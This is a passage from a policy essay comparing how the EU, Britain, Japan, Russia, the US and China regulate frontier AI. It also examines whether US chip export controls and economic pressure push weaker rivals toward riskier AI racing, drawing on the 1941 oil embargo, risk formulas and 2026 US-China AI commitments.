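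The EU gave companies more time to comply with the AI Act because many of the technical standards they need are still unfinished, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a guide by the law firm White & Case. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that politicians also spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness, much as Draghi had. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act is too burdensome for companies, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real."

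Weak growth preceded the delay and officials mentioned it, which are the two usual signs of an economic cause. But the missing standards were also an obstacle, and might have forced a delay even in a booming economy. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, though the Commission's refusal in July to grant a pause suggests that complaints from business were not enough on their own.

The Omnibus left intact the duties that address the dangers of frontier models. According to White & Case, the delay applies only to the chapter on high-risk systems, and the National Law Review confirms that the duties for the largest general-purpose models continue as planned. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce any serious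 risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code explains how to comply, and it covers loss of control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

The Commission's enforcement powers grew in the same summer as the delay. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine a model, order changes and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, authority over many of the products these developers build on their own models. How strictly the office will use these powers is still unknown.

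Europe may have kept its frontier rules partly because they burden few European companies. They apply mostly to a handful of American and Chinese developers, while the high-risk duties apply to thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers. European governments were less strict when their own developers had more to lose. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on frontier models with self-regulation, partly to protect the French developer Mistral and its German rival Aleph Alpha. The attempt failed, but it suggests that Europe might regulate AI less strictly if it had a leading AI industry.

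One European change did affect frontier developers. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal removed a possible future incentive to be careful, but not an existing duty.

### Britain and Japan

Britain has delayed a law on frontier AI while spending generously on testing the technology. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in a weaker form that July, but Parliament had not passed such a law by late 2026.

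The economy probably contributed to the delay of Britain's AI bill. British growth had stalled by the end of 2024, and in January 2025 the government's borrowing costs rose to their highest level since 2008. That month the government published a plan to spread AI through the economy, which it said could be worth up to £47 billion a year. In February, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The first reason has more to do with diplomacy than growth.

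Britain had not yet required any precautions, so it had none to drop. Its AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, tests leading models, sometimes before release, and publishes many of its findings. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its work to security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute therefore still works on some of the most serious frontier dangers, but it depends on companies' cooperation and cannot stop a release. A government worried about growth can support such an institute because it costs little and drives no company away.

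Japan passed its first general AI law in May 2025. It sets up a national AI strategy led by the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate, but contains no fines. Officials can investigate harmful uses and advise the companies responsible. The government said it wanted to make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. Its stated reasons for the law were that Japan was behind in AI and that many of its people were worried about it. In a 2023 government survey, about 9 percent of Japanese people had used generative AI, compared with 46 percent of Americans and 56 percent of Chinese.

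Japan's economy had been weak for decades, but its AI law did not follow a new slowdown or loosen any rules. Japan had always regulated AI lightly, relying on voluntary guidelines, and the law slightly increased the government's power over AI companies. The law's stated aim was to catch up in technology, which is better evidence that Japan's position in the AI race shaped the law than that economic decline did. Because few Japanese companies develop frontier models, the law has little effect on the danger from frontier AI either way.

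### Russia has the motive but not the means

If economic and political trouble were enough to make a government reckless about AI, Russia would be the most reckless of these countries. Its growth fell from about 4 percent in 2024 to 1.0 percent in 2025, and its central bank held interest rates at 21 percent until June 2025 to control wartime inflation. President Vladimir Putin, who has been in power for a quarter of a century and has no safe way to retire, said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

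Russia cannot compete at the frontier. American and European export controls have cut off most of its legal supplies of advanced chips since 2022, and many Russian programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine. The bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex have developed chatbots, but Russia ranked only 31st of 83 countries in a 2024 index of AI capability from Tortoise Media, a British news company. At the start of 2025, Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI.

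A declining state that values victory at 100, defeat at 20 and staying out at 40, as in the earlier example, would rather stay out if it had only a 5 percent chance of winning. Racing would be worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = 24 to it, even if there were no danger. It would gain nothing by waiving safety tests because it would still be far behind the leaders.

A declining power can take other risks with AI. It can remove the safeguards from open-weight models that others have trained, or give automated systems more control over weapons, as Rendall and colleagues fear some states will do with nuclear decisions. Russia's few AI rules would not prevent either. Both dangers depend on how a country uses AI, so they would remain even if every frontier developer tested its models carefully.

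### Six economies compared

Slower-growing economies do not consistently have looser rules for frontier AI. Of the five economies in this section, the United States grew fastest and was the only one to drop a binding duty on frontier developers. The EU lost more of its share of world output than the United States and kept its binding duties, which fits the view that decline makes governments cautious. Japan does not fit that view, because it also lost a large share and imposed almost no duties.

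A country's position in the AI race fits its policy somewhat better than economic decline does. By late 2026, neither Congress nor the Chinese government had passed a law requiring companies to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release, despite the two countries' very different economies and political systems. The EU, which is far behind both, had binding rules. We would expect this if governments avoid burdening their own leading companies. Japan is again an exception, and six economies are too few to rule out other causes, such as party politics in Washington or the EU's habit of regulating consumer products.

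The growth figures are the IMF's for 2025, and the third column is a rough judgment.

| Economy | Growth | Race standing | Direction of AI rules | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.1% | In the lead | Looser in 2025, with pressure to tighten in 2026 | The race with rivals and the burden of differing state laws |
| China | 5.0% | Close behind | Tighter since 2025, mostly for ordinary harms | Development and security together |
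| EU | 1.6% | Far behind | High-risk duties delayed, frontier duties kept | Competitiveness and unfinished standards |
| Britain | 1.3% | Far behind in development, strong in testing | Promised frontier law delayed, testing institute kept | Growth and investment |
| Japan | 1.2% | Far behind | First general law, with no fines | Catching up in AI and easing public worries |
| Russia | 1.0% | Far behind and short of chips | Few binding rules throughout | Technological independence |

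## Does pressing a weaker rival make it take more risk?

Russia wants to lead in AI but lacks the chips, and since October 2022 the United States has been trying to keep the best chips from Chinese developers too. This pressure could make AI more dangerous if weak rivals respond by taking more risks, but it could make AI safer if those risks require more chips and money than weak rivals have.

### The oil embargo of 1941

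Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the standard example of the danger of pressing a rival. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. In late July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's American assets, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps. Japan could still apply to buy some lower-grade American oil, but American officials never released the money to pay for it, so shipments stopped.

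Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that Japan had enough oil for two years, or 18 months if it went to war, and that he was not sure it would win. In September he compared Japan to a patient who would slowly weaken without an operation but might die during it. The navy expected its strength to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's in 1941 to 30 percent by 1944. In November the prime minister, General Hideki Tojo, said he feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" in two or three years if it "just sat tight." Admiral Mitsumasa Yonai, a former prime minister, warned that Japan could lose everything at once by trying to avoid growing poor slowly. Japan attacked in December and soon seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

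Japan could instead have given up its conquests in China, but its leaders refused. In November American officials considered a three-month truce that would have restored some oil in return for a withdrawal from southern Indochina, but they dropped the idea and told Japan to leave China as well.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argued in the 1970s that he wanted to apply only limited pressure, and that officials under Dean Acheson at the State Department made the embargo total. Waldo Heinrichs thought the policy was more deliberate and meant partly to stop Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. Historians also dispute how much the embargo caused the war. On July 2, before the freeze, Japan's leaders had already decided to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States, so the embargo may have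 affected the timing of the attack more than the direction of Japanese policy.

Chips differ from oil in two ways that make the comparison less alarming. A navy burns its oil, but a data center can use the same chips for years, so a country that can't buy new ones has no fixed date when its machines will stop working. Oil also kept Japan's whole economy and armed forces running, while a shortage of AI chips hurts a country's chance of winning the AI race much more than it hurts daily life.

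### Four years of chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long trend toward tighter limits, with interruptions.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China | Tighter |
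| Late 2023 | Rules also cover weaker chips that Nvidia designed to fit the first limits, and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | President Biden's officials issue a worldwide licensing system, which President Trump's officials decline to enforce from May | Tighter, then abandoned |
| January 2026 | Officials judge sales of chips up to Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal | Looser |
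| November 2026 | Exporters need a license for chips in any data center that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, describes the January 2026 change. Quartz (2026) reports that BIS reminded exporters in May that the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, after questions about whether some of them had bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licenses.

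The November rule also restricts Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H200 chips, fewer than half of the 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported using to train the model underlying R1. Data centers that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing controls, and did not mention AI accidents.

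### Slower releases, but no evidence on testing

The controls seem to be slowing some Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai missed its November target for a new flagship model and that the new rule could delay it until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

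Chips are only part of the reason. Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, training a model on a more capable model's answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing it. One source blamed these safeguards for part of Z.ai's delay. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could weaken the effect of the chip controls, so the recent slowdown may be due as much to the American companies' safeguards as to the government's controls.

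Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that in December 2026, after four years of controls, the best Chinese model was still only about three months behind the best public American ones. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Shortages also encourage efficiency. Z.ai says that its latest model, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), matches models about three or four times as large. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect further controls to speed up the country's search for self-sufficiency.

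No published evidence shows whether the controls have made Chinese developers test their models more or less. Z.ai's delay isn't evidence either way, because the company could spend the extra months on safety tests or only on finding chips. A useful study would compare how long a developer tested its models, and with how much computing power, before and after a chip shortage. It would also need to make the same comparison for similar developers that had enough chips.

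Without such a study, the best evidence is indirect. Testing uses the same scarce chips as training, so a chip shortage could reduce testing. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a shortage of cash reduced workplace safety in a similar way, though the comparison is distant.

In Gan's model of three racing companies, halving the computing power that a company uses for capability research lengthens the transition from 18 months to 22.1 months. If its safety program stayed the same, the company would finish with 23 percent more safety knowledge because it had longer to learn. Cutting the share of its computing power that goes to safety by about 60 percent would cancel that gain.

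### Whether the weaker side still thinks it can win

Supporters of pressure argue that fewer chips slow a rival's frontier work and leave more time to make AI safe, though the extra time helps only if someone uses it for safety. A distant rival also gives the leader less reason to hurry. In Gan's model, if one of three companies almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. But the companies in the model are equals, unlike a leader and a weaker rival. American developers also race one another, and the US government removed its main AI reporting rule in January 2025, when the American lead seemed comfortable.

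Opponents argue that a state that is behind will skip tests to catch up, and that economic pressure gives it less to lose. Both arguments fit into the earlier formula for the highest risk of disaster a state will accept. As before, victory is worth 100, defeat 20 and disaster 0, and the other numbers are invented.

| Pressure on the weaker state | Value of staying out | Chance of winning | Highest acceptable risk |
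|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.40 | 23% |
| Broad sanctions that hurt the economy but not AI | 30 | 0.40 | 42% |
| Chip controls that work | 38 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Chip controls that it expects to evade | 38 | 0.40 | 27% |
| Sanctions and chip controls together | 30 | 0.24 | 23% |

Pressure that hurts the weaker country's economy but not its AI industry is the most dangerous kind. Chip controls reduce risk-taking if they convince the weaker government that it can't win, but slightly increase it if the government expects to smuggle chips, rent them or build its own. Adding broad sanctions to effective chip controls cancels the reduction in risk-taking.

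How much risk leaders take depends on how likely they think they are to win, and their estimate may not fall as soon as the controls begin. A government that is only a few months behind and has enough chips for one more generation of models may think this is its best and last chance to win. Japan was in a similar position in 1941, when it still had its fleet and two years of oil. After several years of shortage, the same government might be more like Russia, which gains little by skipping tests. If so, new controls are most dangerous in their first years.

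The calculation also assumes that the weaker state is trying to win. Rendall and colleagues write that so far only Washington seems to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Beijing mainly wants useful AI for its economy, pressure could lead it to join a race it had stayed out of.

Economic weakness can also lead a government to bargain. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Beijing's approach to the May 2026 summit as an attempt, prompted by economic trouble at home, to head off new tariffs and export controls and extend the trade-war truce. This is outside analysts' interpretation of Chinese motives, but it fits the events better than the idea that Beijing was making a desperate gamble.

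### Making restraint worth more

In the same formula, rewards reduce the risk a rival will accept by raising the value of staying out. If trade raises that value from 40 to 48 and the chance of winning stays at 40 percent, the highest acceptable risk falls from 23 to 8 percent. Pressure that lowered the value of staying out to 30 would have to cut the chance of winning to 16 percent to bring the highest acceptable risk down to the same 8 percent.

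However, the reward must not improve the weaker state's chance of winning the race. If the extra trade raised that chance to 53 percent, the whole benefit would disappear. Selling China H200 chips is therefore a poor reward for restraint, while lower tariffs on ordinary goods are a better one. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that China and the United States agreed at their September 2026 summit to more favorable tariffs on $30 billion of "non-sensitive goods" in each direction. Neither side has yet made these tariffs depend on AI safety.

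A reward also has to last. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its uranium centrifuges and accepted inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions, even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, when the agreed maximum was 3.67 percent. Supporters of pressure reply that sanctions had brought Iran to the negotiations. China also has reason to doubt American promises, because the United States loosened its chip rules in January 2026 and tightened them in November.

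Verified limits would make it safer for a weaker state to hold back, because it would not have to fear that its rival had secretly continued. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and companies would train models only in audited facilities. Such an agreement works only if each country can respond in time when the other cheats.

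That time shrinks if both countries keep adding chips during a pause. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. Its equations imply that a transition that takes 18 months at racing speed would take about six and a half months after a two-year pause and only about one month after a five-year pause. Inspectors who need three months to discover cheating might be quick enough early in a pause but much too slow later. A long pause would therefore need limits on the number of chips as well as on training.

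A channel for reporting incidents requires much less of either side. One government could use it to tell the other that a runaway AI system, rather than its army, was attacking a network. Each could also learn from the other's accidents, which the American and Soviet space programs failed to do. But a government that is behind may hide an accident that would reveal how capable its systems are.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

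The United States and China made only modest written commitments in 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI." Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the same terms.

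| Commitment | How the public knows of it |
|---|---|
| September: a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another round by November | Both governments' written statements |
| September: a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written statements |
| November: humans always take part in military decisions that use AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, afterward |
| November: "joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, afterward and without details |

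In the published terms on AI, the US and China commit only to opening a channel for reporting incidents. The terms do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or limit training. Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

The November understanding is weaker still. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks. China's account did state the general principle that AI should stay "always under human control." Neither side has explained how the understanding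 would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The new chip rule, which Bessent's own department had helped write, took effect the day before he spoke, so Washington was increasing the pressure while announcing cooperation.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. China is not a party to it. Gan's paper, Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) and other press reports describe the accord as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race even if Congress made its four steps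 law. Three days after the signing, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls to work with Beijing. The accord may improve safety inside American companies, but it gives Chinese leaders no assurance that those companies will slow down if China does.
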